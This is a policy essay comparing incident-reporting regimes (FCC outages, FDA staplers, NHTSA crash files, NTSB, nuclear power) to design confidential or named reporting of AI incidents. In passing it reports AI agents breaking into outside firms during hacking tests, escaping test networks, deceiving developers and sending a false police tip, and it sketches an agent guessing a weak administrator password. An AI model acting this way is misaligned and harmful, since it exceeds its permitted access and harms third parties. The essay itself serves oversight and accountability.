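Software errors caused 14% of the outages but only 2% of the total damage. About half of the software in a telephone switch existed to detect and correct errors, and staff who watched the switches around the clock could often restart one quickly. Overloads, when too many people try to call at once, caused 6% of the outages but 44% of the damage. A designer who looked only at the number of outages would have given software errors priority over overloads, which did far more damage.

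Enriquez and two colleagues repeated the exercise with reports from 2000. They counted calls that failed to go through as well as customers without service, because an outage at 2 a.m. bothers fewer people than one at noon. Human mistakes caused more than half of the outages. The study came out of a project to design computers that tolerate such mistakes, so the reports were also useful outside the telephone industry.

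Information about computer failures was harder to obtain. In *ROC Part 1*, slides from a 2002 talk, Patterson asked listeners for more failure data and offered to sign a confidentiality agreement. Enriquez and colleagues wrote that if computer outages were as well documented as telephone outages, researchers could study them in the same way.

The reports named the companies, but neither study used the names to sort the failures. Names might still have helped in unclear cases. One company in Alaska reported a two-week outage after an undersea cable failed, and Kuhn could not tell whether customers had been cut off the whole time or the company had switched them to a satellite sooner. A reader who knows which company filed a report can ask it what happened, but Kuhn instead left the case out of the totals.

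Open records also let outsiders notice mistakes in official figures. Enriquez and colleagues counted 203 reports for 2000, while the FCC's February 2004 proposal gave 142. The two may have counted different kinds of filings, and a third person with the original reports could have found out whether they did.

### What replaced them

The FCC kept analyzing the reports for trends, and it publishes limited analyses that combine companies' data and omit their names. Outside researchers can read the FCC's conclusions but can no longer test other explanations against the individual cases.

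People directly affected by an outage also had trouble getting information about it. Wallace Keith (2005) told other network operators in *FCC Outage Reports* that a records request had produced some information about an outage that affected Keith directly, but that such requests took days. Keith suspected that telephone companies liked the new rule because they no longer had to "air their dirty laundry".

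The industry's own committee continued its work, and in 2016 it studied a rise in outages that companies blamed on cut fiber-optic cables. According to ATIS, the industry alliance that sponsors it, the committee found no clear cause but recommended several precautions. The team that studied cable cuts in the 1990s had produced 29 new practices. The easiest improvements may have come first, so this difference doesn't show that confidentiality hindered learning.

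The FCC can also investigate a serious outage and publish what it finds. In April 2014, emergency calls failed across Washington State and in parts of six others. CenturyLink, which provided the service in Washington, blamed a "technical error by a third party vendor" and gave few other details, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage "Terrifying"*.

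The FCC's public report was much more useful. In passages quoted by the technology blog Funky Penguin, the FCC named the vendor, Intrado, and drew on confidential outage reports to explain what went wrong. Intrado had a second center in Miami that could have handled the calls, but the failure was "silent". Staff also lost hours because they thought a separate outage in Oregon had the same cause. Intrado did not understand the extent of the problem until about 2 a.m., when CenturyLink told it that emergency call centers in Washington were cut off.

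That account came from confidential reports, and any company that runs a backup system can learn from it. The FCC's rule therefore still allows the public to learn about particular failures, but the FCC decides which ones, and it investigates only some outages.

### Outages before and after

If secrecy had slowed learning, outages might have become longer or more common after 2004. The figures do not settle whether they did.

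In *Phone Outages Grow More Severe*, Drucker and Schatz reported on an industry study of the FCC's data. The median outage lasted 3.3 hours in the latest four years, up from 2.86 hours in the first eight. This increase is probably not evidence against confidentiality. If the study's data began in 1993, as seems likely, the latest four years were 2001 to 2004, and the reports were still public for most of that time. Some engineers blamed the spread of fiber-optic lines. A fiber-optic line carries far more calls than a copper cable, so a single cut does more damage.

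A separate set of FCC figures on service quality continued to name each company. Over the six years to 2006, the share of switches with outages fell by an average of 11.1% a year, while repair time grew by 5.5% a year. Those years include both the open and the closed period, so the averages can't show the effect of closing the reports.

Counting reports does not help either. Companies filed 219 first reports in 1996, 230 in 1999 and 142 in 2002. In 2004, the FCC extended the reporting rules to wireless and satellite companies and based the threshold on user-minutes, the number of users without service multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. Companies must now report an outage that affects 10,000 users for 90 minutes, which they usually did not have to do under the old rule. The FCC expected the yearly total to rise well above 200 even if networks became no less reliable. Customers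 were also giving up landlines for mobile phones, which changed the networks.

Outage trends don't prove either side's case about the effect of secrecy, because there is no similar telephone network whose reports stayed public to compare against. The clearest evidence of harm is that some people could no longer do specific things they had used the reports for.

### State officials get access again

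State and local officials were among those people. The Department of Homeland Security had recommended in 2004 that state regulators get the reports, but the FCC sent them only to the department and let it decide whom else to tell.

Keeping the reports confidential caused practical problems. A regional emergency telephone authority in Colorado told the FCC that after someone cut a fiber-optic cable in July 2019, the state's regulator could have explained which areas had really lost service if it had been able to read the reports. Massachusetts officials described a similar problem. ATIS opposed wider access, arguing that the reports contained details irrelevant to public safety. The FCC rejected that view in *Disruptions to Communications* (2021).

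Since September 30, 2022, state, tribal and federal agencies with emergency duties have been able to apply for read-only access to reports about their own areas. Each agency gets up to five user accounts, and its staff must take security training. Officials may pass details to others who need them, such as firefighters, and may publish totals that do not identify companies. They need the FCC's permission to publish an individual report.

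Outage reports remain confidential in 2026. So do the daily reports that companies file during hurricanes and other disasters, according to the FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026). The public sees only aggregated figures from the disaster reports. While the disaster system is active in an area, most companies that use it do not have to file ordinary outage reports. In the disaster reports, companies mainly list which equipment is working and how many customers have lost service. This helps rescuers, but other companies will learn less about causes from it than they would from an ordinary final report.

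California, New York and Illinois have chosen a similar arrangement for AI incidents, keeping reports confidential and publishing totals. However, the FCC adopted it after twelve years of open reports and hundreds of shared recommendations, while the states are starting without either.

### Surgical staplers

A case from medicine shows what can happen when the people who need a warning are customers rather than competitors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database of medical-device failures that names each product and its maker. Starting in the late 1990s, it also let some manufacturers report known problems in periodic summaries, which it left out of the database. They still had to report each death individually.

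A March 2019 investigation by Kaiser Health News found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. Many concerned surgical staplers, which cut tissue and seal it with rows of staples. If one jams or misfires, the patient can bleed or develop an infection. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

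The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a stapler lock up during an operation, then searched the public database and found nothing. But in a survey of surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

The FDA ended the program in June 2019 and released the old reports. In 2021, it began requiring a review of these staplers before companies could sell new models. The 10,000 reports do not show how often staplers failed, because surgeons use them in a huge number of operations. But a surgeon who saw only 84 reports might reasonably have blamed a jam on bad luck or poor technique.

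A de-identified report could have warned surgeons that staplers sometimes lock up and reminded them to have another way of closing the wound ready. But they would also have needed to know the maker and model to decide whether to stop using a particular stapler.

### Which details another company needs

The telephone reports and the stapler case suggest that the most useful facts let readers compare a failure with their own situation.

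| Detail | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Root cause and direct cause | Look for the same fault, and for whatever might set it off |
| Make and version of the equipment or software | Check whether they use it too |
| Precautions that were missing or did not work | Add them, or stop relying on them |
| Why the failure lasted so long | Improve alarms and backups |
| The repair and its results | Copy it, or try something else |
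| Name of the company that had the failure | Ask questions, and connect it with the company's other failures |

A telephone company could use the first five without knowing whose network had failed. The steering committee's teams and Kuhn and Enriquez all looked for causes. Knowing the company's name made it convenient for readers to send questions, but an authority could pass them on without revealing the name. NASA's analysts do something similar when they telephone a pilot before publishing an anonymous account.

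Telephone companies also bought much of their equipment from other firms. A report could therefore name the maker of a faulty switch, so that its other customers could check their own, without naming the telephone company that had the outage. But Lucent, which made switches, warned the FCC that its competitors could exploit such details.

The two names are harder to separate in AI because frontier developers build their own models. Whether others need the name depends on what went wrong. Other developers don't need it to check for an open connection like Alder's. But Alder's agent also disregarded signs that its target was real. If the model tends to do this, a bank that uses it to manage its accounts, like the surgeon, needs to know which model it is, and naming the model identifies Alder.

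## What published counts show, and whether anonymity can hold among few companies

A report that names the model can warn the companies that use it. But people will also count named reports, and a developer with seven incidents will look worse than one with three, often wrongly. Leaving the names out doesn't fully solve this, because so few companies build frontier models that readers can often guess which company a report is about.

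### What a count of incidents measures

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many it has, how many it notices and how many of those it passes on:

*reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported*

Suppose Alder and a rival called Birch each have 50 incidents in a year, and both report every incident they find. Alder reads its agents' logs closely and detects 80% of its incidents, while Birch detects 10%. Alder therefore reports 40 and Birch reports 5. Alder looks eight times worse, although it had the same number of incidents and can fix far more of them. If Birch then hired more people to read logs and detected 20%, its count would rise to 10, and a newspaper could fairly write that Birch's reported incidents had doubled.

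OpenAI's public list of 19 incidents has this problem, because the company searched its old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. A developer that never searched might have a shorter list for that reason alone. England's health service told readers to take a high reporting rate as a good sign for the same reason, but a high count can also mean that a company fails often.

An authority could separate the two explanations by measuring detection directly, much as federal inspectors did when they read hospital patients' records. Suppose outside reviewers search a random sample of each developer's logs and find 20 incidents at each. If Alder had already recorded 16 of its 20, its detection rate is about 80%, and we can estimate from its 40 reports that it had about 50 incidents (40 divided by 0.8). If Birch had recorded only 2 of its 20, its detection rate is about 10%, and its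 5 reports also give an estimate of about 50. The estimates would be rough, and the reviewers would miss some incidents too, but readers could see that Birch reported fewer incidents because it detected a smaller share of them.

### Three incidents against seven

Now suppose that both developers detect and report every incident, and Birch has 3 in a year while Alder has 7. Luck could easily explain the difference.

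If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, a count of 3 in a year is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 a year, and a count of 7 with an average of 2.8 to 14.4. These are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true average at least 95% of the time. Both developers could therefore have the same long-run average, such as 5 incidents a year.

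Two ranges can overlap even when the difference isn't due to chance, so it helps to test the difference directly. If Alder and Birch were equally likely to have each of the 10 incidents, a split of 7 to 3 or more lopsided would come up 34% of the time, the same as in 10 coin tosses. Alder would need 12 incidents to Birch's 3 for that chance to fall below 5%, the usual threshold in research. With ten times as many incidents, split 70 to 30, the ranges would be 55 to 88 for Alder and 20 to 43 for Birch, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

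AI incidents are probably even harder to compare than this, because they are not independent. One bad network setting can cause several break-ins in a week. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and everyone treats it as one incident, but a company whose agents broke into three firms on three different days would probably have to report three.

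### Choosing a denominator

Incident counts also don't reflect how much each company's agents do. To compare developers fairly, an analyst has to divide each one's incidents by some measure of activity (the denominator), and the choice of measure can change the result. In this invented example, Alder's agents work on long tasks and Birch's on short ones.

| Measure | Alder | Birch | Who looks worse |
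|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 7 | 3 | Alder |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 0.7 (10 million hours) | 1.5 (2 million hours) | Birch |
| Incidents per million tasks | 3.5 (2 million tasks) | 1.0 (3 million tasks) | Alder |
| Incidents per 1,000 hacking-test runs | 1.0 (7,000 runs) | 1.0 (3,000 runs) | Neither |

With so few incidents, luck could explain every difference in the table. Even with larger numbers, Alder would want to publish its rate per hour and Birch its rate per task, so an authority would have to choose one measure for all companies. Incidents per test run would make sense for escapes from a test network, and incidents per hour or per task for agents that work for customers. But a rate per hour would still count an hour of booking flights the same as a more dangerous hour of hacking with the safeguards turned off.

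Developers hold most of these figures. They know how many tests they run and how long agents work on their own servers. An outside laboratory knows how many tests it ran for them. For models that anyone can download, nobody has the total. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the company with the best information about how much a system is used also has an interest in the result of the comparison. They think a company's own analysis can still be useful, but they want it to explain its definitions and assumptions, and independent researchers to repeat the work where possible.

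### Crash reports on automated vehicles

The United States already publishes named incident reports about one kind of AI system. Since June 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes that happen while software is driving or helping to drive, or within 30 seconds after it stops. The order, last amended in 2025, named 106 companies in May 2026.

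| | Automated driving (the system does all the driving, within set conditions) | Driver assistance (a human must watch the road) |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a person on foot or on a bicycle hit, a vehicle towed | The same, except towing |
| Report the next month | Lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage, or in which the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Nothing |
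| First reports NHTSA expects each year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

NHTSA updates the public files every month. They give the company's name, the vehicle, the place, the month and usually a short account of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for, and the account of the crash.

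The files do not include miles driven or the number of vehicles, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from them, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) pointed out. NHTSA decided in May 2026 not to change this. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and explains that NHTSA did not design it to compare companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also declined to collect data on near misses because of the extra work for companies. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, so critics will probably get another chance to ask for both kinds of data.

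Tesla has filed about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert, a frequent critic of Tesla, believes that its systems also drive more miles than any other carmaker's. NHTSA says that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Tesla could be filing more reports because, like Alder, it has more driving and better detection, or because its system is more dangerous. The counts alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

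Companies also fill in the form differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, which also ran driverless taxis, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 with "None" as the driver would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Towing is also a misleading sign of a bad crash. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the automated vehicle was usually the one standing still. Operators often tow a barely damaged car because its software can't resume driving.

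The 2025 amendment makes it hard to follow even one company over time. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so a company's count could fall that year without any change in its driving. It also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report, so a missing report, which once suggested that a company had forgotten to file, may now mean that there were no crashes.

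People have compared companies anyway, by finding mileage elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) used Waymo's announcements to estimate that its cars had driven between 100 and 130 million miles in four cities during the period it studied, which gives between 4.8 and 6.3 reported crashes per million miles. Results vary more with the estimate of how often human drivers crash. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) used three such estimates and calculated that Tesla's driverless taxis crash 3.5, 4 or nearly 9 times as often as people do. The counts are also small. The 14 crashes in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 8 to 23 every eight months.

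### What researchers learned from the crash reports

Researchers have still learned a lot from the files, mostly by asking questions that don't depend on a company's total. Jang studied which kinds of crash automated vehicles have, which can be done without mileage data. Removing duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes. Jang then used a language model to sort the written accounts by crash type, and compared the crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes.

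Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a share of driverless crashes that was only 19% to 56% of the human share, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path were also less common, though Jang was less sure that how the crashes were sorted had not affected this result. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another car hit them from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. This suggests that driverless cars rarely run into the car ahead, but not that they crash less overall.

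To compare crash rates, researchers need mileage. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues that compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower. Only a few companies choose to publish the mileage that such a study requires, so careful comparisons mostly cover those companies.

The reports can also reveal a defect without any comparison. NHTSA identified 16 crashes involving vehicles driven by software from the company Avride, including some in which the vehicle had changed lanes into another car. It opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride replied that its incidents were becoming less frequent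 per mile, which may be true, but 16 accounts of similar mistakes were enough to show that something needed fixing.

The written accounts can also be misleading because the companies write them. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The language model, using only the company's account, identified this in 7. Jang thinks the companies' wording caused the errors. Accounts also left out important facts. In 46% of the crashes where the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the account did not mention the police and made the crash seem too minor to report to them. An AI authority that publishes companies' accounts should therefore ask for the basic facts in separate boxes, so that readers can check the accounts against them.

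Company names helped Jang discover that Waymo and Cruise filled in the form differently. A code such as "Company C" would have been enough for that if NHTSA had used it consistently. But with so few frontier developers, readers would soon work out which company a code stood for. If they recognized the Hugging Face breach among Company C's incidents, they would know that Company C's other incidents were also OpenAI's.

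### How readers could identify a developer

An account of a single incident usually contains clues to the company's identity, even without a code. Suppose eight developers have to report incidents, and the authority publishes a de-identified account of Alder's break-in at the payroll firm.

| What the account includes | Developers it could describe |
|---|---|
| An AI agent broke into a company | 8 |
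| It happened during a hacking test | 5 that run such tests |
| The test took place in early March | 3 that were about to release a model |
| The victim was a payroll firm | 1, because the firm had told its clients about Alder |

Real incidents would be just as easy to recognize. An account of test agents breaking into an AI model-sharing website in July 2026 could only be about OpenAI, and one about a false homicide tip to a city's police would point to Anthropic.

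Journalists have already identified crashes in NHTSA's files, even though NHTSA removes the day of the month and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect people's privacy. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) connects a heavily redacted report to the death of a school board member in New Jersey. Lambert takes the city, month, vehicle and time of a fatal crash, converts the time to the local time zone and looks for a matching crash in the local news. Tesla's name was already public, so the match revealed only which death the report described. Someone with an anonymous AI report could use the same method to find the company.

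The method works only if someone outside the company wrote about the event. A failed login that nobody noticed leaves nothing to match, so anonymity should last longest for near misses, which companies have the least reason to report. Readers can still identify the developer in a near miss if the account describes an unusual model or test.

Companies can also expose one another by denying involvement. Suppose an authority announces that one of the eight developers lost control of a model. The other seven will want their customers to know it wasn't them, and each can truthfully say so. Once all seven have, everyone will know which company it was, even though nobody has broken a promise of confidentiality.

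### Subtracting what is already known

Publishing totals protects anonymity better than publishing accounts of incidents, but readers can still use subtraction to narrow down who had them. Suppose the yearly total is nine incidents. If Alder announces that it had four and five other developers announce that they had none, the two remaining developers must have had five between them. Each of those two can subtract its own number to find the other's, which the public can't do. A company's closest rivals may therefore learn more from an anonymous total than anyone else does.

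Subtracting one publication's figures from another's can also reveal an unpublished count. Cruise held two kinds of permit in California, and the state published its crashes under only one of them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) took Cruise's driverless crashes from NHTSA's files and subtracted the ones the state had published to get the unpublished number.

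Readers could subtract AI incident totals in the same way. If one table covered all frontier developers and another covered only those with more than $500 million in revenue, the difference would be the number of incidents at the smaller developers. If there were only one smaller developer, readers would know its count.

A very large company can be identifiable even among many others. If NHTSA removed every name from its driver-assistance reports, most of them would still be about Tesla. A frontier developer that ran most of the world's agents would have the same problem.

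### Minimum group sizes

Statistical offices often protect companies by withholding figures that come from too few of them. Three is a common minimum, because if a total comes from only two companies, each can subtract its own share to find the other's. Some offices also withhold a figure if one company accounts for most of it.

California's law requires anonymized totals but sets no minimum. This invented yearly report shows what a minimum would do if five of eight developers had filed reports:

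| Type of incident | Reports | Developers that reported it | Published with a minimum of three | Published with a minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left its test network | 7 | 4 | 7 | Hidden |
| Model deceived its developer | 3 | 2 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Someone stole a model's weights | 1 | 1 | Hidden | Hidden |
| All types | 11 | 5 | 11 | 11 |

With a minimum of three companies, readers can subtract the seven reports of escaped agents from the total of 11 and learn that the two hidden types had four reports between them, but not how many each had. If only one type were hidden, readers could work out its number, so the authority would have to hide a second type, even if enough companies had reported it. With a minimum of five, only the overall total would be left. If Alder had filed four of the seven reports of escaped agents, a rule about dominant companies could remove that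 row even with a minimum of three.

The rule hides the rarest incidents first. In this example those are the deception and the theft, which the public has the most reason to worry about. The authority could combine counts from several years until enough companies had reported each type, but readers would then wait years for a warning about models that developers had long since replaced.

A minimum of three would also rule out every de-identified account, since an account describes one company's incident. An authority that wants to publish accounts could instead remove details from each one until it could plausibly be about any of at least three developers. In the payroll case it would only have to leave out that the victim was a payroll firm. Other developers could still use the advice to check for open connections.

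Weak anonymity still has some value. A rumor that Alder was responsible is less damaging than an official statement, and a plaintiff would need better evidence than a guess. But an authority that promises anonymity and can't provide it will lose reporting companies' trust, as the railroads' doubts about confidentiality suggest. The authority would be more honest if it promised only not to confirm a company's name and warned companies that readers may guess it.

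### Which details are dangerous

Some information should stay out of public reports even if everyone knows the company. The danger usually comes from the technical details, and it lasts longer for some than for others. In Alder's case:

| Detail | How publishing it could do harm | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's name | It could lead intruders to Alder's network | When Alder closes the connection |
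| The open connection | Intruders could look for the same fault at other developers | When those developers have had time to check |
| How the agent guessed the password | Intruders could use the method on any firm with similar passwords | Possibly never |
| The number of people affected | It would not help an intruder | – |

Security is therefore a good reason to withhold Alder's name for a few days, but not for years. It can justify withholding the agent's exact method for much longer. The authority can describe the method in general terms, such as by saying that the agent guessed a weak administrator password, and give the technical details privately to the companies that need them to protect themselves.

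Tesla's driver-assistance reports, by contrast, name the company, but Lambert found that Tesla had withheld the account of the crash in 99.9% of them. Tesla called the accounts confidential business information, which is a claim about competition, not security. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, September 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons, so other carmakers can't learn how to avoid the same failure, even though the public knows whom to blame.

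### Time limits and who should decide

A time limit would keep an incident report secret only for about as long as publishing it is dangerous. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish, which also gives the maker a reason to hurry. An authority could set a similar deadline for publishing incident reports. Without one, nobody has to check whether the danger has passed. The telephone outage reports that the FCC closed to the public in 2004 are still confidential, although companies must have replaced much of the equipment described in them.

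A fixed date could sometimes be too early. Retraining a model can take longer than correcting a line of code, and a developer can't repair copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. The authority should therefore be able to extend the period, but only if the company asks and explains which detail is still dangerous and why. The rest of the report could come out on time.

The company should not make that decision alone. It knows its own systems best, so the authority needs its advice, but it also has the most to gain from secrecy. Carmakers differ widely in what they treat as confidential. According to Lambert, GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their crash accounts, even though they compete with Tesla.

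Tesla has also changed its mind about redacting the accounts of its driverless taxis' crashes. In May 2026 it filed new versions of all 17 reports with the accounts made public, Electrek reported. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the accounts showed that a human had been driving the car remotely in at least two of the crashes, and that one of these drivers had gone over a curb and into a metal fence. Until then, readers might have blamed the software for these crashes. Tesla was still publishing such accounts in September, including one about a pothole in Dallas, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

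Under NHTSA's rules, the company asks for confidentiality and the agency's chief counsel decides. For example, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked the chief counsel to protect information about eight crashes that NHTSA had questioned the company about. Companies can ask to withhold only the three items on NHTSA's list from the public crash files, and the agency warns them that it will publish everything else. But it keeps an item confidential until the chief counsel rules on it, so if the ruling takes years, the company's request is in practice enough to keep the item from the public for that time.

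An AI authority could avoid this by setting a deadline after which it would publish any detail it had not decided to protect. It would need staff who understand the technical risks, since publishing the wrong detail could give intruders a working method. It might also be tempted to hide reports that showed it had ignored a warning, so a court or an independent reviewer should be able to overrule it.

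## Arrangements that combine confidentiality with public naming

An authority can keep incident reports confidential for a limited time. It can also publish some incidents, or some documents about an incident, and keep others confidential. Several American industries already have both a confidential reporting channel and a public one.

| Arrangement | Who files | Who reads the full report | What the public gets, and when | What courts may use |
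|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by severity | The company | The authority; for near misses, a separate body that cannot punish | Named accounts of serious harm within weeks; lessons from near misses without names | Reports of serious harm, but not near-miss reports |
| Delayed naming | The company | The authority | The account at once; the name after repair or a fixed period | Whatever the law allows; delay alone protects nothing |
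| Independent investigation | The company gives notice, and investigators write the report | Everyone | Named findings, usually after one or two years | The facts investigators gathered, but not their board's report |
| Nuclear power | The plant's operator | Everyone, for event reports; only the industry, for safety ratings | A named notice in about a day and a named report in about two months | Event reports have no special protection |
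| Cybersecurity | The company that suffered the attack | Federal agencies | From listed companies, a named notice to investors within days; otherwise anonymized warnings | The investor notice, but not the confidential report |

### Division by severity

Under this arrangement, Alder would have to report any incident that caused serious harm, and the authority would publish the report with Alder's name. Near misses would go to a body with no power to punish, which would keep the reports out of court and publish only the lessons. The Institute of Medicine proposed this arrangement for hospitals in 1999, but Congress enacted only the confidential reporting for near misses.

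The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has suggested a similar division for AI. Its US director, Caroline Jeanmarie, proposed in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that companies be required to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. These tiers don't determine which companies are named publicly, but an authority could name those that file compulsory reports.

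The division makes publicity depend partly on luck. The public reads about Alder if its agent guesses the payroll firm's password, but not if it guesses wrong, even though the open connection and the agent's disregard for the warning signs are the same in both cases.

Alder also has a reason to put a doubtful case in the lower tier. Suppose the agent got into the payroll firm's system and the logs don't clearly show whether it copied anything. On the earlier figures, with a 0.3 chance of discovery, Alder would lose 30 from a named report but only 18 on average from calling the event a near miss. A fine of 50 for misclassifying incidents would make the named report the smaller loss. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends such penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and suggests that regulator-approved auditors could help detect it.

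An authority could instead sort incidents by the harm they might have done. Naming would then depend less on luck, but the most alarming near misses would move into the named tier, and these are the incidents that confidentiality was meant to encourage companies to report.

### Delayed naming

Under delayed naming, Alder files its report and the authority publishes the account without Alder's name as soon as that is safe. The authority adds the name when Alder has fixed the fault or when a set period, such as a year, has passed.

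The delay improves candor only if old news does less damage. Suppose waiting a year cuts the harm to Alder's reputation from 20 to 12. With legal exposure still at 10, the total harm from reporting falls from 30 to 22.

| | Immediate naming | Naming after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | 30 | 22 |
| Chance of discovery above which Alder reports without a fine | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Fine needed if the chance of discovery is 0.3 | More than 40 | About 14 |
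| Average saving from the second engineer, who costs 2 | 3 | 2.2 |

In this example, a much smaller fine is enough to make Alder report, and Alder still hires the engineer. But if the delay cut the reputational harm to 8, the engineer would save Alder only 1.8, and Alder would not hire one.

No regulator seems to have tried this with safety incidents, but the Federal Reserve does something like it with loans. Banks that borrow from its discount window, a source of short-term loans, worry that the news will make them look weak. Since 2010, the law has required the Federal Reserve to publish each borrower's name about two years after the loan. Many banks are still reluctant to borrow, as they were before the law, and a two-year delay doesn't address their fear that other banks will guess within days that they borrowed.

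A developer whose incident had an outside victim faces the same problem, so delay is more useful for incidents that left no public trace.

Whether a report stays confidential until the problem is repaired or until a set date matters a great deal. Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), written with three other groups, concerns the rule requiring listed companies to tell investors about serious cyberattacks. The letter argues that a company allowed to wait until repairs are finished could hide a breach for years, or forever, and cites an IBM average of 258 days to contain one. That average appears to include the time before a company notices the breach, so repairs probably take less time. But the letter gives good examples of publicity that didn't stop repairs or criminal investigations. The public learned about the attacks on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline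 and Change Healthcare before the companies had finished their repairs.

A year may be too long a wait for a bank that runs Alder's model, because Alder may have withdrawn the model by the time the authority publishes the name. Delayed naming would therefore also need a private way to inform customers and victims.

### Investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot fine an airline or ground its planes. When a plane crashes, the operator must notify the board immediately. Investigators collect the flight recorders, interview the crew and examine the wreckage. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions may help gather facts, but the board excludes representatives of insurers or claimants.

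The board usually publishes a preliminary account in about a month and later opens a public file of evidence. Its findings, the probable cause and its recommendations tend to take another year or more. All of these documents name the operator.

The board has already investigated a fatal failure of an AI system. In March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later, the board reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact and that Uber kept emergency braking disabled whenever its software was driving. In its final report, in November 2019, the board explained that Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Other developers could then check their own software for the same mistake, and the public knew that Uber had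 made it.

Nobody may use the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, under the U.S. Code. This protection has three limits:

- It applies to civil suits for damages. The wording does not cover criminal trials.
- It applies to the board's own report, which contains the probable cause. The board treats its investigators' factual report as a separate document and does not object if a court admits it, according to eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*.
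- It does not make the airline's own records secret, so a plaintiff can still ask for them.

Lawyers can misjudge the line between a board report and the investigators' factual report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a case in which one side argued that it had taken only facts from a board report. A federal court in Washington State still struck out the report, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. A lawyer who wants those facts in evidence has to find them elsewhere, such as in the investigators' factual report.

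The law therefore lets the board give a frank opinion about what caused a crash without deciding who pays for it. The law gives the airline little protection from lawsuits and none from bad publicity. Airlines still report crashes because they can't hide them.

The board's main weakness is that it can only recommend changes, so even a well-reasoned public report that names the company can go unheeded for decades. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic controls that would stop a train when the crew failed to. Congress did not require them until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and railroads finished installing them in 2020.

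The board sometimes investigates near misses. In February 2023, a FedEx cargo plane came close to landing on a Southwest jet taking off in fog in Austin, Texas. Nobody was hurt, and the board still published a full investigation report naming both airlines. But the two crews and the control tower knew what had happened. An AI investigation board would need another way to hear about a near miss inside a developer's test network.

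### Open notices and closed ratings in nuclear power

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not learned of the earlier event and made the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

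The industry responded in 1979 by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs a closed system beside the government's open one.

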